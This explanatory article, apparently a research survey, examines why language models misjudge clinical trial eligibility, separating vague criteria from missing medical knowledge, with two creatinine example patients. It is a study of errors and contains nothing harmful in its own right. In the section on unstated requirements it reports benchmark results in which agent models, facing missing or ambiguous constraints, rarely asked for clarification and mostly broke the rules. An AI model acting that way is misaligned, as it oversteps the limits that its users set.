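# Vague criteria or missing medical knowledge: finding the cause of language model errors in clinical eligibility screening

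## How a language model screens patients, and where an error can enter

Eligibility screening means deciding whether a patient may enter a particular clinical trial, which is a study that tests a treatment on people. The trial's planners list the conditions for taking part, called eligibility criteria, in advance. Inclusion criteria are what a participant must have, such as a certain diagnosis or an age above 18, and exclusion criteria are what keeps a person out, such as pregnancy or a recent heart attack. *Eligibility criteria*, a glossary entry from NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, explains that choosing participants who are similar in age, disease and earlier treatment makes it more likely that the results come from the therapy than from other factors or chance.

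The evidence for each condition is in the patient's record, among test results, prescriptions, discharge letters and years of doctors' notes. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano et al., 2024) reports that over 80% of the relevant information is free text and that screening one patient for a late-stage cancer trial can take almost an hour. Language models can read the criteria and the notes, so hospitals and research groups have begun to use them for initial screening. *Translating evidence into practice*, for instance, describes a hospital system that identified a larger share of eligible patients than manual screening did and excluded ineligible ones about as reliably.

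These systems still misjudge some patients' eligibility, and the fix depends on the cause. The people who run the trial need to rewrite a vague criterion, while a model that lacks a medical fact needs to be replaced with a better one or given medical text that includes the fact.

### From single criteria to a verdict on the patient

Many systems break the job into criterion-level decisions, each covering one patient and one criterion. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such system, TrialGPT. The model receives a patient note with numbered sentences, some background on the trial and the list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes an explanation, then lists the relevant sentences from the note, and finally gives a label. The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information"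 and "not applicable"; exclusion criteria have a parallel set. Three physicians checked 1,015 of these decisions by GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-4 was right in 87.3% of them, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the individual experts.

Someone, or some program, must then turn the separate answers into a patient-level verdict. NCATS's *Inclusion criteria* gives the rule in words: a participant has to meet the inclusion criteria and must not meet any of the exclusion criteria. Let I₁ to Iₘ stand for "the patient meets inclusion criterion 1 … m", and E₁ to Eₙ for the same with the exclusion criteria. Then

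eligible = (I₁ and I₂ and … and Iₘ) and not (E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₙ)

*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, states the same rule with three outcomes. A patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, whatever the other answers. A patient who meets no exclusion criterion but fails an inclusion criterion is irrelevant to the trial, and everyone else is eligible. The formula accepts only yes or no, so it needs a missing-data rule, an instruction that sets the answer when the record lacks a needed fact.

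A patient is eligible only if every condition holds, so one wrong answer can change the verdict. The physicians' sample for TrialGPT had about ten criteria per patient-trial pair. If each decision had an 87.3% chance of being right and errors were independent, all ten would be right about a quarter of the time. Fewer verdicts are wrong than this suggests, because on exclusion criteria TrialGPT tended to confuse "not excluded" with "not enough information" or "not applicable", none of which rules a patient out. Ghosh and colleagues cite one system, tested on six stroke trials, whose F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.91 per criterion to 0.81 per trial.

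Newer results are better documented. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0, a successor that judges a whole trial at once. On 900 pairings of patients and trials at the US National Cancer Institute, it agreed with the clinicians' consensus 89.0% of the time. The clinicians who reviewed the same pairings agreed with the consensus about 94% of the time, but their own votes had counted towards it, which raises their figure. The main test used GPT-4.1, already an old model by September 2026, but supplementary runs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a similar overall pattern.

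### One criterion, two patients

The example from here on is the criterion "serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal". Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level points to poor kidney function. The criterion comes from n2c2, a 2018 public competition in which programs had to judge 13 criteria from the real, anonymised notes of diabetic patients. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the entries.

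Patient A is a man whose creatinine was 1.9 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) two years ago and 1.0 last month. The first reading is high and the second is normal, so whether he meets the criterion depends on which reading counts.

Patient B is a woman with a single creatinine reading of 1.2 mg/dL. UCSF Health, the University of California, San Francisco hospital system, gives the normal range as 0.7 to 1.3 for men and 0.6 to 1.1 for women, who often have less muscle and therefore less creatinine. Her reading is high for a woman but would be normal for a man, so whether she meets the criterion depends on a medical fact, the normal range for women.

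In tests by Wornow and colleagues, GPT-4 misjudged this criterion for 8 of 86 patients. For four of them, it answered "not met" where the answer key had "met", and for the other four it did the reverse. Any of the causes in the table below could have produced these errors.

### The steps of one decision

| Step | Error that can enter | How it might look for creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Read the criterion | Specification gap | Nothing in the text fixes which of Patient A's readings counts |
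| Find the evidence | Evidence error | The model overlooks last month's result |
| Recall the medical fact | Knowledge gap | The model knows only the men's limit and passes Patient B as normal |
| Apply the rule | Application error | The model writes that 1.2 exceeds the limit of 1.1, then answers "not met" |
| Answer | Random variation between runs | The same prompt yields "met" once and "not met" the next time |
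| Score the answer | Wrong reference label | The key has Patient B as "not met", so a correct "met" counts as an error |

Analysts divide the work into these steps, but a model that answers in one pass might not carry them out separately. Errors at different steps can also produce the same wrong answer. If a model wrongly classifies Patient B's creatinine as normal, it may lack the limit for women, or it may have failed to identify the patient as a woman.

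A specification gap is a question that a criterion leaves open and that only the people running the trial can settle. The n2c2 organisers' annotation guidelines, which Spasic and colleagues reprint, address Patient A's problem by giving the time period for creatinine as "any". Spasic and colleagues still found no clear guideline for records with different values at different dates, and trained a classifier to infer from labelled examples how to treat them. Wornow and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a short definition with no time period. In their main set-up, GPT-4 judged each note separately, and a program then counted the criterion as met if any note passed. Patient A meets the criterion under that procedure, but the rule for choosing between his readings was in the program, not in the text GPT-4 received.

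An evidence error occurs when the model misses or misreads a fact in the patient record. Clinical notes contain many ambiguities that can cause one. "CR" can mean creatinine or a controlled-release tablet, and Spasic and colleagues quote a line that reports two blood values together, 40 and 1.0 "respectively", of which only the second is creatinine. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's explanations for Wornow and colleagues listed outdated laboratory values among the most common errors, with HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as their example. That example is debatable, because the n2c2 definition requires "any" HbA1c value between 6.5% and 9.5%, and an old value may meet it.

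A knowledge gap is a medical fact the model lacks, which a textbook or a specialist who has never seen the trial could supply. The fact may be a number or a relationship between terms. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise that two terms were synonyms, or that one was a subtype of the other.

In an application error, the model has the rule, the medical fact and the patient data but still draws the wrong conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues describe a visible form, in which the model's explanation is right but its label contradicts it. The wording of exclusion criteria can also cause these errors. Jin and colleagues note that "Pregnancy" and "The patient should not be pregnant" can both appear as exclusion criteria and serve the same purpose, but read literally, the second would exclude everyone who is not pregnant. Application errors are also hard to tell from knowledge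 gaps by their results. Ghosh and colleagues object to studies counting "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" as independent types, because missing knowledge often causes the incorrect reasoning.

Some recent systems don't use the model for this step. In *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, which concerns an Alzheimer's drug, the model only extracts facts from consultation reports, and fixed rules determine eligibility. The combination reached an accuracy of 0.94 on held-out cases, within the range of the human raters. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that translates the criteria and the patient's facts into logical formulas. The decision then comes from a solver, a program that checks whether all the formulas can be true together. The model can still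 make mistakes when it translates the text, but the logic after that point is sound.

Random variation means that the same input produces different answers on different runs. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and a model that reasons afresh each time can reason differently about identical cases. Jin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. Ghosh and colleagues still list the lack of guaranteed repeatability as a core limitation of these models.

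The last place an error can enter is the reference label, the expert answer used to score the model. Careful studies use several reviewers to set it. Fang and colleagues collected three clinicians' judgments on each pairing and called in a fourth clinician when the three differed. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* used two reviewers and a third for disputes. Routine data can be much less reliable. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that about 7.5% of the routine entries in its hospital data on radiotherapy patients did not match the reviewed values. The model's output differed from a specific value in 8.6% of the test cases, so errors in the routine data were nearly as common as the model's apparent errors. There are signs of the same problem in n2c2, where experts often disagreed with each other.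 The clinicians working with Wornow and colleagues judged 67% of GPT-4's explanations for its supposedly wrong decisions to be fully correct.

Experts may also set a written criterion aside on purpose. One trial in the study by Fang and colleagues required that the patient's cancer had progressed on a certain drug, with no other treatment in between. The patient had received such a treatment, so TrialGPT 2.0 rejected the trial, but the clinicians kept it as a reasonable option to discuss. They were choosing recommendations rather than ruling on eligibility. If their choice had been used as the reference label for the criterion, however, the model would have been marked wrong for following the text.

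### Telling the two main causes apart

To tell a specification gap from a knowledge gap, an analyst can ask who could supply the missing information. It is a specification gap if only the trial team could, and a knowledge gap if a specialist with no access to the protocol (the trial's full written plan) could. A kidney specialist could explain Patient A's two readings but still not know which one the trial counts, whereas the same specialist could settle Patient B's case immediately. The test assumes that something is missing, so the analyst first has to check that the model read the record correctly and made the comparison correctly.

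Surface features of a criterion, such as its length, are a poor substitute for the test. In the pancreatic cancer study, the models disagreed more with the human reviewers on longer criteria. A longer criterion leaves more room for unstated conditions, but it probably also requires more medical facts and more steps of logic.

Vague criteria and missing medical knowledge are sometimes hard to tell apart. An experienced specialist might guess that a trial wants the latest creatinine reading, since it reflects the current state of the kidneys. But that would be a guess about what the trial team intended, so Patient A's problem is still not a lack of medical knowledge. For n2c2, whose criterion uses the word "any", the guess would probably also be wrong.

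"The upper limit of normal" also varies between sources. Florida Health Finder's *Creatinine blood test* is nearly identical to the UCSF Health page but gives a women's range of 0.5 to 0.95 mg/dL. Patient B's 1.2 is high on either page, but a woman with 1.0 would be normal on one and high on the other, and nobody could learn from a textbook which laboratory's limit the trial uses. Spasic and colleagues had to choose a limit and used 1.5, which would classify Patient B as normal. Judging Patient B against this criterion therefore requires medical knowledge, whereas judging a woman with 1.0 requires the criterion to specify which limit applies.

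A single decision can require both medical knowledge and a clearer criterion. TrialGPT 2.0 ruled a patient out of a trial of first-line treatment (the first treatment given for a cancer) because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians saw that doctors had given those drugs after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of a different cancer, which left the lung tumour effectively untreated. An oncologist could work that out without seeing the protocol, but the trial team has to decide whether the trial accepts a patient who has had any previous chemotherapy.

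Confusing the two causes matters most when someone tries to fix the error. Suppose the trial team rewrites the criterion as "serum creatinine above 1.3 mg/dL for men or 1.1 mg/dL for women". The new wording specifies which limits apply, which was the team's decision to make. It also supplies the fact the model lacked about Patient B, so the model now screens Patient B correctly even though its medical knowledge hasn't changed. Patient A's eligibility remains unclear because the wording still gives no date. An analyst who saw only Patient B's answer improve would blame the criterion for an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge.

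## What eligibility criteria leave unsaid, and how far experts agree

A criterion can leave open a threshold, a time window, the meaning of a term, the way several conditions combine, or how much clinical judgement it allows. Most of the examples below come from the n2c2 competition, which was also the source of the creatinine criterion. Wornow and colleagues reprint the competition's original definitions. The last example comes from an Alzheimer's trial. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* tried to apply that trial's criteria to a database of Florida patients.

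| Type of gap | Wording | What the trial team would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Current alcohol use over weekly recommended limits" | Whose limits apply, and how many drinks they allow |
| Time window | "Diagnosis of ketoacidosis in the past year" | Whether the year ends at the first visit, at consent or at the first dose |
| Meaning of a term | "Taken a dietary supplement (excluding vitamin D) in the past 2 months" | Whether calcium carbonate counts if the patient takes it for heartburn |
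| Combination of conditions | "2 or more of" four signs of advanced heart disease, including a past heart attack and "ischemia, past or present" | Whether one heart attack counts once or twice |
| Clinical judgement | Abnormal laboratory values "must be judged not clinically significant by the investigator" | How abnormal a value the investigator may overlook |

Medical knowledge helps with these questions but doesn't answer them. Ischaemia means the heart muscle gets too little blood, and a heart attack is the damage that results when this lasts too long. A cardiologist therefore knows that one old heart attack could satisfy two of the four conditions, but not whether the organisers meant to count it twice.

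Punctuation can also leave a criterion's meaning unclear. Another n2c2 criterion reads "History of intra-abdominal surgery, small or large intestine resection, or small bowel obstruction". If these are three alternatives, a patient whose bowel obstruction cleared without an operation meets the criterion. When Wornow and colleagues reworded the definitions for GPT-4, they listed obstruction as a form of surgery, so the same patient might not qualify. GPT-4 made 17 of its 81 errors on this criterion, more than on any other, although the count alone doesn't show whether the wording caused them.

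Criteria that call for clinical judgement are a special case because trial teams often leave them open on purpose. In the Alzheimer's trial, for example, a fixed limit would have stopped investigators from accepting a patient with a harmless abnormality. A screening model can't settle such a criterion from the criterion's text, so the model's most useful answer is that the investigator has to decide.

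A computer may be unable to check a criterion even when the criterion is clear. Of the 36 criteria in the Alzheimer's trial, 11 could not be checked against the Florida database and 7 could be checked only in part. Some depended on an investigator's opinion. Others were clear but needed data the database didn't hold, such as a brain scan with no sign of focal disease.

### How common the gaps are

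The most direct count comes from *Analysis of Eligibility Criteria Complexity in Clinical Trials* (Ross, Tu and colleagues, 2010), which classified 1,000 randomly chosen criteria from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public trial register, as it stood in December 2003. The paper set aside 68 criteria as incomprehensible or as not narrowing who could enrol. Of these, 32 were incomplete statements and 31 excluded nobody, such as "History of breast cancer allowed".

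Of the other 932 criteria, 25% described timing loosely, with words such as "prior" or "current", and only 4% tied a clear period to a definite date. About 19% required clinical judgement without explaining how to exercise it, and 24% depended on information outside the criterion. These percentages overlap because one criterion could fall into several groups.

Not all of these are specification gaps. One example of clinical judgement is "eligible for statin therapy", which Ross and colleagues expected an average clinician to understand, so a model that gets it wrong may lack medical knowledge. Their example of outside information is "No evidence of metastases", which doesn't name the cancer, though the trial's title usually would. They had also removed the context themselves, including whether each criterion was for inclusion or exclusion. The 25% with loose timing comes closest to a count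 of real gaps, but it is based on one author's reading.

In *Clinical trial recruiters' experiences working with trial eligibility criteria*, Cragg, McMahon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 823 people who assess patients for trials in the UK. About 79% had found problems with the criteria in some of their trials, and another 9% in most. Of the 671 people who described the problems, 67% mentioned unclear criteria, 34% mentioned criteria that were hard to apply in practice, such as tests at short notice, and 14% questioned whether a criterion was needed. Among respondents who had found problems, 27% said these had led to wrong inclusions and 40% to wrong exclusions. The survey measured people's experiences rather than how many criteria caused problems, and any of the three kinds of problem could have led to the wrong decisions.

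### Register entries and full protocols

Ross and colleagues warn that entries on public registers can be simplified versions of the real criteria, so a criterion that is vague there may be clear in the trial's protocol. Formatting can remove information too. According to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, 117,906 of 302,091 records (39%) didn't follow the expected layout, a bulleted list under separate headings for inclusion and exclusion. A program that splits such an entry into single criteria may lose track of whether "pregnancy" is a requirement or a reason for exclusion.

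An analyst who suspects a gap should therefore check the protocol first. If the register entry gives no date for the creatinine test but the protocol does, the model's input still had a specification gap, which the analyst can fix by adding the protocol's wording. The trial team needs to write new wording only if the protocol gives no date either.

In the UK survey, 56% of respondents worked mainly from the protocol, yet complaints about clarity were still the most common. This gives some reason to doubt Wornow and colleagues' suggestion that the detailed protocols of real trials would make their own rewording of the criteria unnecessary.

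### What models do with an unstated requirement

A human screener who notices a gap in the criteria can ask the trial office, but a model often chooses one interpretation and answers. The best measurements of this behaviour come from outside medicine.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often models meet unstated requirements. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks compared the output with all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, as many eligibility rules do.

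The guesses were also unstable. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Results on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much across prompts. None of the three tasks is clinical. In a further test on health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements, but giving health advice differs from screening. The main models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025.

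*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 48 tasks, again not clinical, were jobs for software agents, such as setting file permissions or writing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and others in which one kind of information was ambiguous or missing. One kind was the constraints, the rules on what the model was allowed to do.

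With complete instructions, the models followed the constraints in 98.7% of runs. Compliance fell to 46.6% when a constraint was ambiguous and to 4.7% when it was missing. The models rarely stopped to ask. They completed the task in 77.5% of runs with a missing constraint, about as often as with complete instructions (77.0%). The low compliance with missing constraints doesn't indicate poor reasoning, because a model can't know a rule it hasn't been given, and the researchers had deliberately included tools that broke the rules.

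The two studies differ so much partly because they omitted different kinds of requirements. Yang and colleagues omitted requirements that many users would want, so a model could often guess them from general practice, while Huang and colleagues omitted restrictions specific to one task. Eligibility criteria can have both kinds of gap. Ordinary clinical practice suggests which of Patient A's readings to use, though not always correctly. But if a criterion requires a break from earlier treatment without specifying its length, practice may not indicate whether the team meant four weeks or six.

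### Why the answer key comes first

The answer key also depends on the annotator's interpretation of the criterion. A model might use Patient A's latest reading and answer "not met", while the key lists "met" because the annotator counted any high reading. An analyst who accepts the key might then test the model's knowledge of kidney disease and find no gaps.

The explanation depends on what the trial team intended. If they wanted the latest reading, the model was right and the label is wrong. If they wanted any reading, the model guessed wrongly because the criterion didn't specify which readings count. If they never decided, there is no correct answer to score against. Until someone checks the label, the analyst doesn't know whether the model made an error.

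Researchers often check labels by having two experts judge the same cases separately. The percentage of cases on which they agree makes them look more reliable than they are, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* gives the formula:

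kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of cases on which the experts agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement.

Suppose two doctors judge the creatinine criterion for 100 patients, and each answers "met" for 30 and "not met" for 70. They agree on "met" for 20 patients and on "not met" for 60, so P(A) is 0.80. By chance, both would say "met" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and "not met" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so P(E) is 0.58. Then

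kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

Now suppose that high creatinine is rarer, and each doctor answers "met" for only 15 patients. They still agree on 80 patients (5 "met" and 75 "not met"), but P(E) rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22, even though the criterion is no vaguer than before. Kappa can be low just because nearly all the patients get the same answer.

### The n2c2 labels and the audit of GPT-4's explanations

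The n2c2 benchmark contains 288 patients, 202 for developing a system and 86 for testing it. For each patient, two medical experts marked each of the 13 criteria, all inclusion criteria, as "met" or "not met". The kappa for their agreement was 0.54.

Lopsided answers may explain part of that figure. In the test set, 97% of patients made their own medical decisions, 3% had a history of drug abuse, and none had had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in the past year. The task probably explains another part. Its organisers, Stubbs, Filannino and colleagues (2019), acknowledge in *Cohort selection for clinical trials* that it left room for the annotators' domain knowledge and intuition. They also report that teams who consulted medical professionals were more likely to find a high share of the qualifying patients, which suggests that medical knowledge mattered as well as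 wording.

Another limitation of the benchmark for studying specification gaps is that it imitates a trial that never took place, so there is no trial team to ask. The organisers' guidelines settle some questions, such as which creatinine readings count, but nobody can say which interpretation of a criterion is correct when the guidelines don't settle it.

Wornow and colleagues had two clinicians audit 486 of GPT-4's explanations. For each criterion, they sampled 20 decisions that matched the key and 20 that didn't, or all the mismatches if there were fewer. The clinicians rated the explanations as follows:

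| GPT-4's decision | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the key | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Differed from the key | 67% | 8% | 25% |

Wornow and colleagues conclude that in such cases, either the answer key was wrong or clinicians can legitimately disagree. The 67% is not the share of wrong labels, because the clinicians rated how well each explanation matched the patient's record. An explanation can describe the record accurately but rely on a different reading of the criterion from the annotators'. A persuasive argument from GPT-4 may also have swayed the clinicians. The limit of 20 per criterion gives the criteria with the most errors less weight than they have in the full results.

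Even so, the clinicians rejected only a quarter of the explanations GPT-4 gave for its apparent errors. Anyone who sorted those errors by cause without rechecking the labels would probably include some decisions that GPT-4 got right.

### Higher agreement in pancreatic cancer, and the trouble with length

Experts agreed much more closely in *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (PANCR-AI). Two oncologists judged 341 patient-trial pairs without knowing each other's answers and reached a kappa of 0.83. The criteria came from the sponsors' protocols, which may have made them clearer than n2c2's short definitions.

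Other features of the study made agreement easier. The oncologists read a structured summary of each case instead of several clinical notes. The researchers had removed criteria that the summaries couldn't answer, including life expectancy, which is partly a matter of judgement. They had also set a rule for missing data that favoured eligibility. The difference between 0.54 and 0.83 therefore doesn't measure how much clearer protocol wording is.

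The study tested GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, all old models by December 2026. The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria, whether length was measured in words or characters, and this held when the researchers analysed several factors together. Clarifying a criterion usually makes it longer, so the result may not mean that longer criteria are vaguer. A creatinine criterion that specified both the limit and the date would be longer and clearer than the n2c2 version. The n2c2 definition of advanced heart disease is long because the organisers spelled out what "advanced" means.

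Long criteria may instead be harder because they require more work. *Computational Framework for Structuring and Analyzing Clinical Trial Criteria* measures that work by counting the variables, or separate pieces of information, that a screener needs. Three full protocols, with 8 to 39 criteria each, needed between 22 and 159 variables. Between 4% and 22% of these were harder to obtain because the screener had to combine other variables to get them. This count could help test whether models fail on long criteria because there is more to find and combine, but it doesn't measure vagueness either.

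The PANCR-AI researchers also noticed that the models had trouble identifying clinically relevant past events and recent conditions that had already resolved. Even a criterion as short as "no active infection" can require deciding what is still relevant, which can take both medical knowledge and a rule from the trial team.

### Why experts disagree

*An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* treats high agreement as a sign of a well-defined task. Wornow and colleagues infer from the low agreement on n2c2 that the definitions didn't fully capture how the annotators had labelled the patients. But experts also disagree because one of them is in a hurry, overlooks a document or knows less about the disease.

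Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, examined the causes of such disagreements. Their study concerns the long medical histories of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and not trial screening, although some questions asked whether a patient qualified for a treatment. Two oncologists answered each of 500 questions and agreed on 326. A senior haematologist then settled another 143 and classified what had happened:

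| Outcome of the haematologist's review | Share of the 143 cases |
|---|---|
| The two answers were equivalent | 39.2% |
| One expert made an error or omission that wouldn't change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
| The experts reached conclusions that would change treatment | 8.4% |
| The question or the evidence was ambiguous | 7.0% |
| Only one expert gave an answer | 5.6% |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 3.5% |

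Ambiguity accounted for only ten cases of disagreement, and small errors and omissions for more than a third, so disagreement in this study was poor evidence that a criterion was vague.

The share due to ambiguity could well be higher for trial criteria. The questions had fixed answer formats, and the oncologists had trained on them beforehand. The haematologist who classified the disagreements had also drafted the questions, and may have missed ambiguities in their own wording. Both oncologists declined to answer another 29 questions, some perhaps because they were ambiguous, and the researchers excluded these.

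The answer key in this study also contained mistakes, even though two experts and, where needed, a third had worked on it. The haematologist reviewed 115 cases in which the AI system's answer differed from the key. The key was wrong in 9.6% of them, and in another 33.9% the system's answer was acceptable or the case was ambiguous. More than four in ten of the apparent errors were therefore not clear errors by the system.

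Researchers can test whether an unstated rule causes a disagreement by writing the rule down and asking the experts again. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* did this with 51 statements that models had extracted from research on a type of cancer treatment. Two experts first agreed on only 55% of the statements, mainly because one was stricter than the other. After they received written scoring rules, they agreed on 92%. Kappa rose only from 0.05 to 0.29, because nearly all the statements were correct, which made chance agreement high. The rules probably explain most of the improvement, but the experts were also seeing the statements for the second time and may have corrected some oversights.

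A high kappa can also mislead, because it may reflect shared training rather than a clear criterion. Two kidney specialists might both choose Patient A's latest creatinine reading out of habit, and both would be wrong under the n2c2 guidelines.

Voting can also hide disagreement between annotators. In the TrialGPT evaluation by Jin and colleagues, a label became the consensus if two of the three annotators chose it, and they discussed a case again only if all three differed. This is a sensible way to produce an answer key, but a two-to-one vote may be the only sign that a criterion has two readings, so researchers who want to study the causes of model errors should keep the individual votes.

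They should also ask each expert to write down how they read the criterion, which passage in the record they used and which medical fact they relied on. If two experts disagree about Patient A because one used the latest creatinine result and the other used any result, the criterion has a gap. If they disagree because one of them never saw last month's result, the cause is an oversight. If they disagree about Patient B because one applied the men's limit to a woman, that expert made a medical mistake.

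## Sorting errors by reading explanations and tracing rules

The most common way to find out why a model misjudged a patient's eligibility is to read its explanation. An analyst collects the decisions that differ from the answer key, reads each explanation alongside the criterion and the patient's record, and assigns the error to a category. A second person independently categorizes the same errors. The two then measure their agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa, and resolve their disagreements.

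A model's explanation can distinguish between causes that lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a model rejects Patient B, the woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. If its explanation gives the upper limit for women as 1.3, the error is in the medical fact. If the explanation is that 1.2 is normal for a man, the model has misread the patient's sex in the record. An explanation that contains only the word "normal" is consistent with either error.

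### What each set of categories can express

The result of sorting errors depends on which categories the raters can choose from. In *Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials*, den Hamer, Schoor and colleagues (2023) tested an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on ten invented patients and 4,135 criteria from 146 trials. They sorted its errors into incorrect reasoning, incorrect or insufficient knowledge, and incorrect reading. Only one medical professional reviewed the output, so there was no second opinion to compare with theirs.

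The study's table lists 85 reasoning errors, 38 reading errors and 13 knowledge errors on criteria that could be judged from the patient profiles. These add up to 136, though the text gives 132, and about 10% of them are knowledge errors. The model made another 442 errors on criteria that couldn't be judged from the profiles, and the researchers automatically classed all of these as incorrect reasoning. If these are included, knowledge errors make up only 2% of the total.

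None of the three categories fits errors caused by a vague criterion. The researchers took the categories from earlier work on how models answer medical questions, which usually have one right answer. They noticed that the model was overconfident when a criterion was unclear, but a rater would have had to put such an error in one of the three categories, most likely incorrect reasoning.

Nievas, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Matching Patients to Clinical Trials*, sorted GPT-4's errors into six types. Two involve the patient's note, where the model either fails to infer something the note implies or assumes something it doesn't contain. Two are errors of logic, where the model either misreads a criterion that contains a negation or explains the case correctly but gives the wrong answer. "Expert opinion needed" covers questions the model should have left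 to an investigator, such as whether a certain medication is acceptable. "Wrong outcome" covers plain misjudgements.

Of these types, only "expert opinion needed" clearly describes a specification gap, and it covers only gaps that call for clinical judgement. A missing date or threshold doesn't clearly fit any type. Neither does missing medical knowledge, although Ghosh and colleagues list this study among those that count it separately. The closest-sounding type, "lack of information", concerns the patient's note.

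Errors from both causes can therefore end up under "wrong outcome", which describes the result without explaining it. In the paper's example, a patient had major depression and the criterion required a healthy patient. GPT-4 answered "no relevant information". It may have failed to treat depression as an illness, which a doctor could have corrected. Or it may have taken "healthy" to mean physically healthy, in which case whether it was wrong depends on what the trial team meant.

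In their survey, Ghosh and colleagues propose a taxonomy with three main groups: errors in extracting information, errors in reasoning, and inconsistencies between explanation and answer. Missing knowledge is a subtype of reasoning error, as is failure to draw conclusions from the context, so recording only the main group doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge. The closest category to a specification gap is "premature decisions", in which the model decides even though something the criterion requires, such as an expert's opinion, is missing. A rater could put the case of Patient A's two creatinine readings there, but could also classify it as a misread time period, which is an extraction error. Ghosh and colleagues don't use the taxonomy to count errors.

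### What "improper processing" hides

Beattie, Owens and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Augmented Clinical Trial Screening*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 criteria of a head and neck cancer trial. They refined their prompts on 20 patients and evaluated the models on another 54. GPT-4's median accuracy across the prompts was 84% per criterion.

AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise, but Challenges Remain in Improving Inefficient Clinical Trial Screening* (2025) reports that researchers reviewed 21 errors each from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In 95% of GPT-4's errors, the model had found the relevant text but processed it improperly, and in the other 5% it had failed to find the text. For GPT-3.5, the shares were 71% and 29%.

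GPT-4 missed the relevant text once, and GPT-3.5 missed it six times. Even if both models made the same mix of errors, samples this small would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models, but GPT-4 seems to have rarely overlooked the relevant text.

The 95% figure is of little help in explaining why GPT-4 went wrong after that. Improper processing includes misinterpreted dates, locations and clinical requirements, so the category would include the specification gap behind Patient A's case, the knowledge gap behind Patient B's, and application errors. Some prompts also contained expert guidance, which may have supplied unstated rules or medical facts and so prevented some errors that would otherwise have been counted.

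Language models don't always make errors with dates. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* reports no errors involving the time between an event and the tumour board meeting, where specialists discuss a patient's case. Having the meeting as a fixed date to count from may have helped the models avoid such errors.

The table shows where a rater would probably put the errors on Patients A and B under each scheme.

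| Scheme | Patient A: the criterion doesn't say which reading counts | Patient B: the model lacks the limit for women |
|---|---|---|
| den Hamer and colleagues | Incorrect reasoning | Incorrect or insufficient knowledge |
| Nievas and colleagues | Wrong outcome | Wrong outcome |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Premature decision, or misread time period | Reasoning error, subtype lack of knowledge |
| Beattie and colleagues | Improper processing | Improper processing |

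### A scheme with a category for unclear terms

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) gave unclear wording its own category in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*. In this non-clinical study, models read the titles and abstracts of software engineering papers and decided whether each belonged in a literature review. The task resembles eligibility screening because the models applied written inclusion and exclusion criteria, and people judged the same papers independently. The study covered six reviews and just over 1,000 papers, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, two inexpensive models from 2025.

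The researchers sorted 108 disagreements between models and people. The last column gives the closest match among the causes of screening errors.

| Cause of the disagreement | Number | Closest match in eligibility screening |
|---|---|---|
| The model inferred the wrong topic | 36 | Mostly application errors |
| The paper touched on the topic but had another focus | 23 | Application error, or specification gap if the criteria don't say how central the topic must be |
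| The boundary of a term was unclear | 19 | Mostly specification gaps |
| The abstract left out needed information | 13 | Missing data in the record |
| The model gave too much weight to a keyword | 8 | Application error |
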